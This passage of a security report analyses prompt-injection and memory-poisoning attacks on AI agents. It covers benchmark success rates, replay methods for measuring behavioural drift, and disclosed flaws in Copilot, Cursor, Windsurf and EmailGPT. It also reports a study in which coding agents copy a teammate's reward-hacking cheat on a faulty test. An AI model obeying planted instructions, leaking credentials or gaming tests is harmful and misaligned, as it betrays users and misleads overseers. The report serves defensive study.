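In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so this result may overstate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attackers. The 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful second measure, although that benchmark allows 15 attempts.

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Luna did best in OpenAI's tests at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did worst, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Sol at 20.0%. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

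In another OpenAI test, instructions from other agents on a simulated message board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this scenario to provoke failures, which helps explain why Sol's rate was so much higher than its 3.77% against GPT-Red.

### What repeated attempts add

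An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Claude Opus 5, with p = 0.002 and k = 15, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Anthropic reports only 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the formula gives between 2.2% and 3.7%. Even 2.2% is above the reported figure, so there must be another cause.

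The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios are impossible to break and that attacks on the remaining one succeed 5.6% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.2%. With 15 attempts per scenario, the weak scenario is broken 58% of the time and the others never are, so the average is 58% divided by 28, or about 2.1%. Repeated successes in the weak scenario don't raise this average, because a scenario counts as broken after the first success.

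More generally, if p₁, …, pₙ are the success rates in n scenarios and p̄ is their average, then

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

with equality, for more than one attempt, only if all the scenarios are equally difficult. The example with a single weak scenario is an extreme case, and the real distribution is probably less lopsided. However, there is good evidence that difficulty varies. For Fable 5.1, the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

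The gap is larger for weaker models, where rounding hardly matters. The table includes an older result for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports on a different Gray Swan benchmark with especially strong attacks:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
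| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

If the attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent and the scenarios equally difficult, attacks would have succeeded in almost every scenario within 100 attempts. They failed in more than a third of the scenarios, which is reassuring overall but also means that the risk is concentrated in particular tasks. A company whose agent performs one of these tasks faces a much higher risk than average, and it can only find this out by testing that task many times.

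The same reasoning applies when an attacker sends one email to a thousand companies that use the same agent. Because the attempts are not independent, an email that fails against one company will probably fail against many, and one that works may work against many at once. With a success rate of 0.2%, the expected number of victims is two, but the likely outcomes could be none or dozens.

### The limits of testing one step

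Some tests examine an even smaller unit than the competition's single turn. Bazinska and colleagues, for example, grade only the model's next output. This may miss harm that comes several steps later. Planted text might cause the office assistant to save a false note about where a supplier wants its invoices sent. The note looks harmless, but a month later the assistant uses it to send an invoice to the attacker.

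Bazinska and colleagues reply that researchers can test such an attack as a chain of single calls, because a language model keeps no memory of its own between them. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the steps, then

P(harm) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁ and s₂)

Suppose the assistant saves the false note 40% of the time, a saved note returns to the context in 50% of the cases where it is relevant, and the assistant then acts on it 20% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in 4% of cases. A test of the first call alone would estimate this risk poorly, giving 40% if it counted a saved note as a success and zero if it counted only misdirected invoices.

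The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on someone knowing which chain to test. An agent may reach the same harmful result by several routes, and a researcher who foresees only one will underestimate the danger. The second step in the example also depends on the memory software rather than the model. Bazinska and colleagues deliberately exclude such software, though they acknowledge that it is crucial to the security of real agents.

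When researchers test single calls, they don't need to simulate a whole company with working inboxes and databases, and they can give many models exactly the same situation. If an attack succeeds, they know that the model's output was at fault and not the surrounding program. Testing this way allowed Bazinska and colleagues to compare 34 models in ten applications, each with three levels of defence, using attacks selected from 194,331 they had crowdsourced. They found that models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but that larger models were not consistently more secure than smaller ones.

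Single-call tests therefore work well for choosing a model, but they are less useful for deciding whether to give an agent a particular tool, especially one whose effects appear late. A developer who wants to add memory to the office assistant would learn more from running complete tasks over several sessions and checking which emails the assistant sends.

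## Behavioural drift caused by an attacker

Behavioural drift is a change in what an agent tends to do, measured against how it would act without the suspected cause. If the office assistant starts recommending one supplier more often, a test over several sessions may reveal the change, but it won't show whether an attacker caused it. To find that out, someone has to recreate the situation without the suspected cause and see what the assistant does.

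### Drift as a comparison

Let x be the task and everything that has happened in the session so far, m a suspect piece of text, such as a saved memory, and b a behaviour, such as recommending supplier A. The drift that m causes is

drift = P(b | x, with m) − P(b | x, without m)

A drift of 0.05 means that the assistant recommends supplier A five more times in every hundred because of the memory. Comparing the assistant's recommendations in March with those in April would not measure this, because other things may have changed in the meantime:

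| Other cause | Example | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The assistant gives different answers to the same question | Run both versions many times |
| A model update | The provider replaces the model in April | Use the same model for both versions |
| Goal drift over a long task | A summary drops the employee's early instruction to compare prices | Start both versions from the same point in the session |
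| New facts | Supplier A cuts its prices | Give both versions the same documents |

Attention drift, the shift of weight between tokens that may help to explain prompt leakage, differs from behavioural drift because it happens inside the model and need not change what the agent does. For example, in a small test reported in *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found that the open model GPT-OSS-20B paid some attention to planted text but never saved the false memory that the attacker wanted.

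### Measuring drift by replaying a decision

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, measure the drift that a single memory causes. Their agents retrieve four memories at each step, and the researchers test each memory as follows:

1. They restore the agent, its tools and its surroundings to their state just before an action.
2. They let the agent continue with all its retrieved memories. This is the original branch.
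3. They return to the same starting point and neutralise one memory. A language model rewrites it to remove any suspected harmful instruction but keep the useful facts. The agent then continues under the same conditions, with the same random seed.
4. They compare the two branches.
5. They repeat the pair three times and take a majority vote on each result.

Both branches use the same model and share the same history, so neither a model update nor the length of the session can explain a difference between them. The repetitions reduce the effect of random variation.

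#### The four-part score

Let a be the agent's next action in the original branch and a⁽ᵏ⁾ its next action after the researchers neutralise memory k. They compare the two actions in three ways:

| Comparison | Equals 1 when | Example with the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| δ_tool | a and a⁽ᵏ⁾ use different tools or kinds of operation | It sends an email instead of searching the documents |
| δ_arg | The arguments differ, such as a recipient, filter or destination | It sends the email to a different address |
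| δ_exec | The required calls, their order or the intended output differ | It sends an order before checking for approval, instead of after |

The action has changed if any of the three equals 1:

y_act = 1 if δ_tool = 1 or δ_arg = 1 or δ_exec = 1, and otherwise 0

The rest of the score depends on what happens by the end of the task:

- y_att = 1 if the attack succeeds in the original branch and fails after neutralisation.
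- y_vio = 1 if the agent breaks a rule in the original branch and does not after neutralisation.
- y_task = 1 if the user's task fails in the original branch and succeeds after neutralisation.

The memory's score is the list (y_act, y_att, y_vio, y_task). The last three parts count only improvements, while y_act counts any relevant change. A score of (1, 0, 0, 0) therefore means that the memory affects what the agent does next, as memories are meant to, with no evidence of harm.

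#### The airline booking

Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that retrieves five memories before it searches for a flight and pays. The second memory looks suspicious because its wording is statistically unusual, it closely matches the task, and the model gives it a lot of attention. The third looks like a routine note about payments, but it contains an attacker's payment address. The agent follows the note, sends the user's credentials to the attacker and reports a successful booking.

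Neutralising the second memory changes nothing important, so it scores (0, 0, 0, 0). Neutralising the third changes the payment address and stops the leak. The tool is the same in both branches, but its arguments differ, so δ_arg and y_act equal 1. The attack and the rule violation (sending credentials to an unauthorised address) both disappear, so y_att and y_vio also equal 1. The value of y_task depends on how the evaluator treats the original booking. If the booking counts as a success, there was no failure to recover from, so y_task is 0.

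A user who saw only the confirmation would have no reason to complain. A filter for strange text would probably have removed the wrong memory.

#### What a replay can miss

The harm often doesn't show in the next action. In one of the study's training sets, which contained 7,251 scored memories, neutralising the memory removed the attack in 1,585 cases but changed the next action in only 850. So in at least 735 cases, the attack disappeared although the next action stayed the same. The branches may have diverged later, or the automatic comparison may have missed a difference. Either way, an investigator needs to follow the task to its end.

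A harmful memory can also escape detection if it has a duplicate. Suppose two notes give the same false payment address. Neutralising either one leaves the other in place, so the agent still pays the attacker and both notes score zero. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that testing one memory at a time misses such interactions. In one of their own test cases, three of the four retrieved memories contained the same planted rule, so the problem is realistic.

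The result also depends on the rewriting, because the second branch stays poisoned if the language model misses the harmful part of a memory. The researchers discarded pairs in which neutralisation had failed or had damaged useful content, so their scores describe the cases where the rewriting worked. Replays are too slow for routine use, so the researchers trained a model to predict the scores in live operation.

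### Experiments on memory poisoning

The best-studied way to cause drift is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile entries in an agent's long-term memory. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent may save something to memory. It may follow an instruction in its context, or follow a system prompt that has it keep whatever seems useful. It may also save a summary when its context fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, attackers got their entries into memory 50% of the time on average, and the retrieval rate in later sessions averaged 41%. Agents that read and wrote memory more readily were easier to attack.

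#### Saving a false memory and acting on it

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the stages separately on six models that were current in May 2026. They first gave each model 700 documents containing planted text. In 500 of them, the text was meant to create a false memory about the user, such as a preference or belief. In the other 200, the false memory concerned the agent's actions, such as where to upload files. They then placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents.

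This table covers models that manage their own memory. The "acted on" columns are for requests related to the false memory, once the model had retrieved it:

| Model | False preference or belief: saved | Acted on | False rule about actions: saved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |
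| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false rule about actions, but it followed such a rule 60% of the time if one was already in memory. It therefore resisted the attack mostly by not saving false rules, which would help much less if a false entry got into memory another way.

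When requests were related to the false memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests with false preferences and beliefs, and in 3% to 66% of tests with false rules about actions. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% and 5%, respectively. A false memory about file uploads, for instance, has little effect on a conversation about lunch, so someone who checks for drift with a few random questions will probably miss the change.

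These figures are higher because the researchers used an automated process to refine the planted text. An older attack without this refinement made GPT-5.5 save a false preference or belief only 4% of the time, but it worked 79% of the time on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose only attacks that had already worked, so the results show that real products have the weakness but don't measure how common it is.

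#### One poisoned result, many later tasks

The memory software matters as well as the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a single tool result and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Their benchmark has 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each task is a separate session, so the planted text can affect later tasks only through memory.

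They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results for the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work:

| Memory system | Later tasks where the agent retrieved planted text | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once | Sequences affected, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
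| Letta | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |

Agents often retrieved planted text without pursuing the attacker's goal. In four of the systems, they pursued it in about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved such text, and in Mem0 in only 14%. Counting every poisoned retrieval as drift would therefore overstate the drift considerably.

The systems differ partly because A-MEM searches notes about whole sessions, which tend to preserve the planted text, while Graphiti also stores the text but returns short facts about relationships that may leave it out.

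In a further test, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, because the planted text had to compete with those conversations. But these sequences ran to as many as 60 sessions, so even a rare effect had many chances to appear. With Memora, the attack affected 45% of sequences at least once. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) similarly found that a poisoned memory could make an agent leak private data after many harmless interactions.

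Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did, which then serves as a precedent. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of poisoned retrievals included such later copies, and the refined attacks raised this to between 37% and 63%. These copies are common enough to seriously undermine any test that neutralises one memory at a time.

#### Attack success and drift

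Pan and colleagues tested three kinds of memory poisoning against undefended agents on three benchmarks, and the attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time. MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack that plants records of tasks that never happened, succeeded 48%, 23% and 20% of the time. The attack that Pulipaka and colleagues developed reached 77%, but in that test the agent completed only 11.5% of its legitimate tasks, so a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

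An attack success rate counts every time the attacker gets the desired result, including times when the agent would have produced it anyway, so it can overstate drift. The overstatement is small if the goal is to send invoices to a stranger, which an agent would almost never do unprompted, but it can be large if the goal is to recommend a popular brand. If the agent recommends that brand 60% of the time with the attacker's false memory and 50% without it, the success rate is 60% but the drift is 10 percentage points.

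### Planted recommendations in deployed assistants

Companies have already tried to influence the memories of real assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to add promotional content to an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

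The prompts were behind buttons and links that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers can add to a website.

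This is a direct prompt injection, since the planted instruction arrives in the user's own message. Training a model to distrust web pages and tool results would not stop it, because the instruction looks like a request from the user to remember something.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure whether they changed any recommendations. It says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its most worrying example, a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies want to cause drift and have the means to try, but it does not show how often they succeed.

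Dash and colleagues also cite 2025 reports of memory poisoning in Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications.

### Drift without an outside attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

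Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

The size of the drift depends heavily on the comparison. The 4% comes from teams where nobody had cheated so far, perhaps because cheating was harder on their problems. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. 44% of agents cheated when the record contained none, and 96% did when it contained one. That increase of 52 percentage points is well below the 87-point difference between 7% and 94%.

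Much of the remaining gap probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and did not receive it.

The effect also varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in the record it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

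Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Some of the drift carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat faced a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

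#### What the study implies for attacks

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the set-up resembles an attack in which an outsider controls one member of a team. The shared record did not have to contain any instruction to cheat, so a filter that searches for hidden commands could find nothing wrong with it. This supports the idea that an attacker could shift an agent's behaviour by example alone.

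However, the agents were already trying to pass the tests, and the cheat helped them do it. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, and a teammate's code showed them a method that worked. Leaking a file for an attacker would not help an agent in this way, and Vaid did not test whether agents would copy a teammate's leak. Vaid also used only programming problems. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker would succeed by planting a bad example.

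### A slight preference for one supplier

Most of these experiments were designed to detect large effects. Suppose instead that the office assistant chooses between two equally good suppliers, A and B. It normally recommends each half the time, but after an employee clicks a summary button, it recommends A 55% of the time.

#### How many runs would show the change?

Suppose an investigator runs the assistant n times with the suspect memory and n times without it. Let p₀ be the true rate of recommending A without the memory and p₁ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

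n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Rate without the memory | Rate with the memory | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 52% | about 9,800 |

Detecting a drift half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Vaid typically used 84 agents per condition, enough by this formula to detect a rise from 50% to about 71%. That was more than enough for the effects in those experiments, but a sample of that size would usually miss a preference of five percentage points.

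Replaying the same decisions with and without the memory can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the two branches differ only when the memory changes the choice, and every change is towards A. About 160 pairs would then be enough, because they would probably include at least six such changes. Real agents vary more than this, so the number needed is probably between 160 and 1,562.

DriftGuard's majority vote suits strong effects on individual decisions. If neutralising a memory changes a particular choice 10% of the time, the probability that at least two of three replays show a change is

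3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the vote would miss the effect about 97% of the time. To find a slight preference, an investigator should add up the results of many decisions instead of voting on each one.

It also helps to have a particular memory in mind before testing, because an investigator who tests 20 harmless memories at the 5% level should expect one false alarm.

#### When does a preference become unsafe?

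A statistical test can show that a memory changed the recommendations, but not whether the change is acceptable. If the finance director told the assistant to favour supplier A, a five-point shift would be a mild response to a legitimate instruction. If supplier A planted the same sentence in memory, the same shift would be a partial compromise.

The soundness condition of Qu and colleagues is the strictest standard. It requires that text irrelevant to the correct answer not change the agent's decision at all, so even a one-point shift towards A would fail. This is a good definition of integrity, but it would be impractical as a threshold for action because nobody can run enough tests to rule out every tiny effect.

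A more practical threshold depends on how much harm the drift does. Suppose the company places 2,000 orders a year and supplier A charges €40 more per order for the same goods. A five-point drift moves 100 orders to A and costs the company €4,000 a year. The company may decide detecting this isn't worth thousands of test runs, though it should still delete the memory if it finds it. If the orders are for medical equipment and A's products sometimes fail, a single changed order could be unsafe.

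DriftGuard's score alone would not be enough to judge this case. The assistant recommends a real supplier in both branches and completes the task, so y_task is 0. y_vio can equal 1 only if the company has a rule that the recommendation breaks. If the company tells the assistant to rank suppliers only by price, quality and delivery time, an evaluator can check each recommendation against those criteria. Without such a rule, the replay shows only that the action changed, and a person has to decide whether the change matters.

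## How a limited compromise leads to an unsafe action

If the office assistant leans towards supplier A, the company loses nothing until somebody places an order. Most partial compromises need some further step like this before they do harm. Four things must all happen:

1. The attacker gains something limited, such as a piece of information or some influence over the agent's next step.
2. The system treats the resulting request as authorised.
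3. The action takes effect before any check stops it.
4. The effect is harmful or hard to undo.

Sending a reply counts as an action, so the list also covers an agent that simply tells an attacker a secret.

As with the false note about invoices, the probability of harm is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose a planted email influences the assistant 3% of the time, the system accepts 90% of the resulting requests, checks miss half of those, and 20% of the resulting actions do real harm. The probability that a planted email does real harm is then 0.27%. Halving any factor halves this probability, and reducing any factor to zero eliminates it, so a company can start with whichever factor is cheapest to reduce.

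For example, an outsider's email might tell the office assistant to send the finance handbook to a stranger. The company could stop this in four ways:

| What the company removes | How | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The gain | It keeps email from unknown senders out of the assistant's context | The assistant never reads the instruction |
| The authorisation | It lets the assistant write only to people the employee has named | The mail software rejects the stranger's address |
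| The lack of a check | It holds outgoing email until the employee approves it | The employee sees the address and cancels |
| The harmful effect | It gives the assistant only documents that are already public | The stranger receives nothing secret |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also holds that no security violation has occurred if software stops a prohibited action before it runs, whatever the model attempted. But the planted email is still in the inbox, and it may yet cause an unsafe action by a route the company has not blocked.

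Authorisation is often the easiest condition for an attacker to meet, because the agent already has it. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes an agent that handles support tickets and, after reading a hostile one, copies login tokens from the company's database into a public comment thread. The agent uses its own account and approved tools, so the audit log shows only routine operations. Park notes that the usual database permissions control which tables an agent may open, but do not restrict it to the rows it needs for a particular ticket.

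Willison (2025) gives a shorter list of conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The list covers data theft well, but an agent can also do harm without sending anything. In another of Park's scenarios, a support ticket causes the agent to encrypt every customer's email address inside the database with a key that only the attacker has. Blocking outgoing traffic would not help the company recover those addresses.

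Four disclosed flaws show how the conditions combine in real products. Only one of them, EchoLeak, has a fix that the vendor has confirmed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, the planted-email flaw mentioned earlier, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. When an employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the attacker's email, Copilot could include confidential details in its answer, formatted so that the employee's application sent them to the attacker's server.

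The attacker influenced a single Copilot answer, but Copilot treated the search for confidential material as authorised because it ran with the employee's permissions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that three safeguards could have prevented the leak, but all of them failed. A classifier missed the planted instructions, a filter on Copilot's answers left an outside link in place, and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could contact did not block the transfer. Nobody could get the data back once it had reached the attacker's server.

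Reddy and Gujral describe the result as full privilege escalation. In this report's terms it was a partial compromise, because the attacker could influence what Copilot retrieved and wrote but could not make it do anything else, such as send an email. The flaw was still critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

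The repair took months. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw after studying Copilot for about three months, and reported it in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. The final fix ran on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began to strip some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Excluding outside messages leaves the attacker nothing to gain, but it also makes Copilot ignore useful email from customers and suppliers.

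EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, but did not explain how it knew this. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence of anyone targeting them. The only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click. Willison had already seen similar flaws in a dozen products, but they required the user to click a link.

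### The Jira ticket and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and developers often connect it to Jira, which tracks bugs and other work as tickets. Some companies automatically copy customer support messages into Jira, so an outsider can create a ticket by sending an email. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes two tests of what such a ticket could make Cursor do.

In the first test, the ticket openly asked for secrets stored with the project's code, and Cursor refused. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found a login token and sent it out. Cursor was in auto-run mode, in which the agent carries out tool calls without asking the developer.

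The second test targeted cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the computer, using a dummy file the researcher had created. Cursor refused several tickets, but eventually found the credentials and prepared a request that would have sent them to an outside website. It did not send the request because the researcher had switched off auto-run mode as a precaution, so Cursor had to wait for approval.

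By that point, the ticket had influenced the agent, and Cursor had read the credentials using access it already had. A setting meant to protect files outside the project was on, but it did not stop the agent from reading them. If the credentials had been real, only the approval step would have kept the attacker from getting a working login.

The approval step was a better safeguard than the model's refusals. An attacker can easily get past a refusal by rewording the ticket, but rewording does not hide the agent's request to contact an unfamiliar website. Approval still depends on a developer reading that request. The Zenity researcher calls approving every tool call exhausting and describes auto-run mode as common, so many developers may have given up this protection.

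Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied three days later that it was a known issue, and advised users to connect only to sources of trusted content and to hide sensitive files from the agent. Zenity Labs mentions no patch or victims. Cursor fixed some similar flaws in version 1.3, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, but the Jira case was not among them.

#### A harmless test inside real companies

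A year later, researchers at Tenet tried a related attack on agents outside the laboratory. They planted fake bug reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and coding agents read the reports when developers asked for help with unresolved errors. Agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with a success rate of 85%.

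The only condition missing in these companies was a harmful effect, because Tenet had chosen harmless code. The agents acted on an outsider's instruction before anyone could object. This is much stronger evidence of exposure than a test on a researcher's own computer, but it does not show that criminals have used the method.

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a filter for the specific text used in the test. The filter stops copies of the demonstration but does little about other wordings. Tenet said a broader fix on Sentry's side would be difficult because the underlying problem is that agents treat tool results as instructions.

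### Windsurf's web-reading tool

Windsurf is another code editor with an AI agent. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a 2025 post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how text planted in a source file could make the agent leak a developer's passwords and keys. The developer only had to ask Windsurf to analyse the file. The agent then read a configuration file that held secrets and passed its contents to an outside server through a tool for reading web pages.

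A tool that only reads web pages can still leak data, because every web request sends information to the server that receives it. Windsurf ran its web-reading tool without asking for approval, perhaps because reading a page seems harmless. The attacker therefore only had to influence one step, and no check stopped the request that leaked the data. The researcher recommended requiring approval for unfamiliar servers, or keeping a list of trusted sites that the agent could read without approval.

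The researcher reported the flaw on 30 May 2025 and published it about three months later, after Windsurf had acknowledged the report but stopped answering questions. Windsurf then said it would work on fixes but gave no date. The post does not name any victims.

Other researchers had similar difficulties. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records that Windsurf did not answer messages sent in August and September, before publication in October. According to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025), Windsurf did respond to a report about instructions hidden in file names, arguing that a dialogue asking developers whether they trust a project's authors partly reduces the risk. The dialogue helps when a project is obviously suspicious, but much less when an outsider adds one file to a project the developer already trusts.

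It is unclear whether Windsurf has since blocked the 2025 attack through the web-reading tool. *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, lists demonstrated ways of leaking data among the product's main risks, but that does not establish that the attack still works.

Anthropic built a stricter rule into the web-reading tool in its Claude chat application. Willison explains that the tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. If a planted instruction told Claude to attach private data to some other address, ordinary software would refuse the request, whatever the model decided. The rule removes Claude's authorisation to open such addresses, so blocking them doesn't depend on a developer's patience.

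However, in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the rule and used it to extract private information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar oversight in Claude Code. Anthropic required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but mistakenly exempted another. Removing a condition therefore stops the harm only if the restriction covers every way of producing the same effect.

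### EmailGPT

EmailGPT, the subject of CVE-2024-5184, was a browser extension that helped people write emails in Gmail with OpenAI's models. Black Duck (2024) reported that anyone with access to the service could make it reveal its system prompt, run requests its developers had not intended, or both. This was a direct prompt injection, with the user as the attacker.

The attacker gained the text of the prompt and use of a paid model. The service treated every request as authorised and sent it to OpenAI on the developers' account. Black Duck warned of lost intellectual property, interrupted service and direct financial loss, since the developers paid for each request. It did not report that an attacker could read or send other people's email. A single unwanted request would do little damage, so capping each user's requests would have prevented most of the financial harm even with the injection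 flaw unfixed.

Black Duck scored the flaw's severity 6.5, or medium, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 9.1, or critical. Black Duck also scored the flaw as having no effect on availability, which is hard to reconcile with its advisory's mention of denial of service.

A June 2024 assessment in the official record, MITRE's *Prompt Injection in EmailGPT* (2024), lists no known exploitation and only a partial technical impact. The developers never responded to Black Duck's three attempts to contact them, and Black Duck advised users to remove the application immediately. The security company SentinelOne lists no patch.

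### Does a leaked prompt make later attacks easier?

Yang and colleagues argue that prompt leakage can enable severe follow-on attacks. They cite Windsurf and EmailGPT as examples, but the original reports support this claim less well than the citation suggests.

Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who exposes EmailGPT's system prompt and bypasses its execution controls. Black Duck presents the leaked prompt and the unwanted requests as two possible results of the same flaw. It does not report that the leak helped anyone make those requests, so the case is not evidence that leaks assist later attacks.

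Windsurf is a better example. The researcher began by reading its system prompt for tools that an attacker could misuse, and noticed the web-reading tool. A later post, Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, reports that the prompt also led the researcher to a memory tool that ran without approval. An attacker could use that tool to carry planted instructions into future sessions.

But the researcher might have found both tools without the prompt, for instance by installing Windsurf and watching how it worked. The successful attack does not show how much time the prompt saved or whether it made the planted text more persuasive. One leaked prompt can still help an attacker target many people, because users of the same product normally have much the same system prompt.

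Yang and colleagues also argue that leaked defence rules help attackers design requests that get around those rules. This is plausible, but the earlier work they cite studied an image generator's safety filters, not an agent with tools.

#### Evidence from the Gray Swan competition

Participants in the Gray Swan competition had more information than many leaks would provide, although they did not see the full tool definitions. About 97% of their attempts still failed, so knowing how an agent is set up is not enough to control it.

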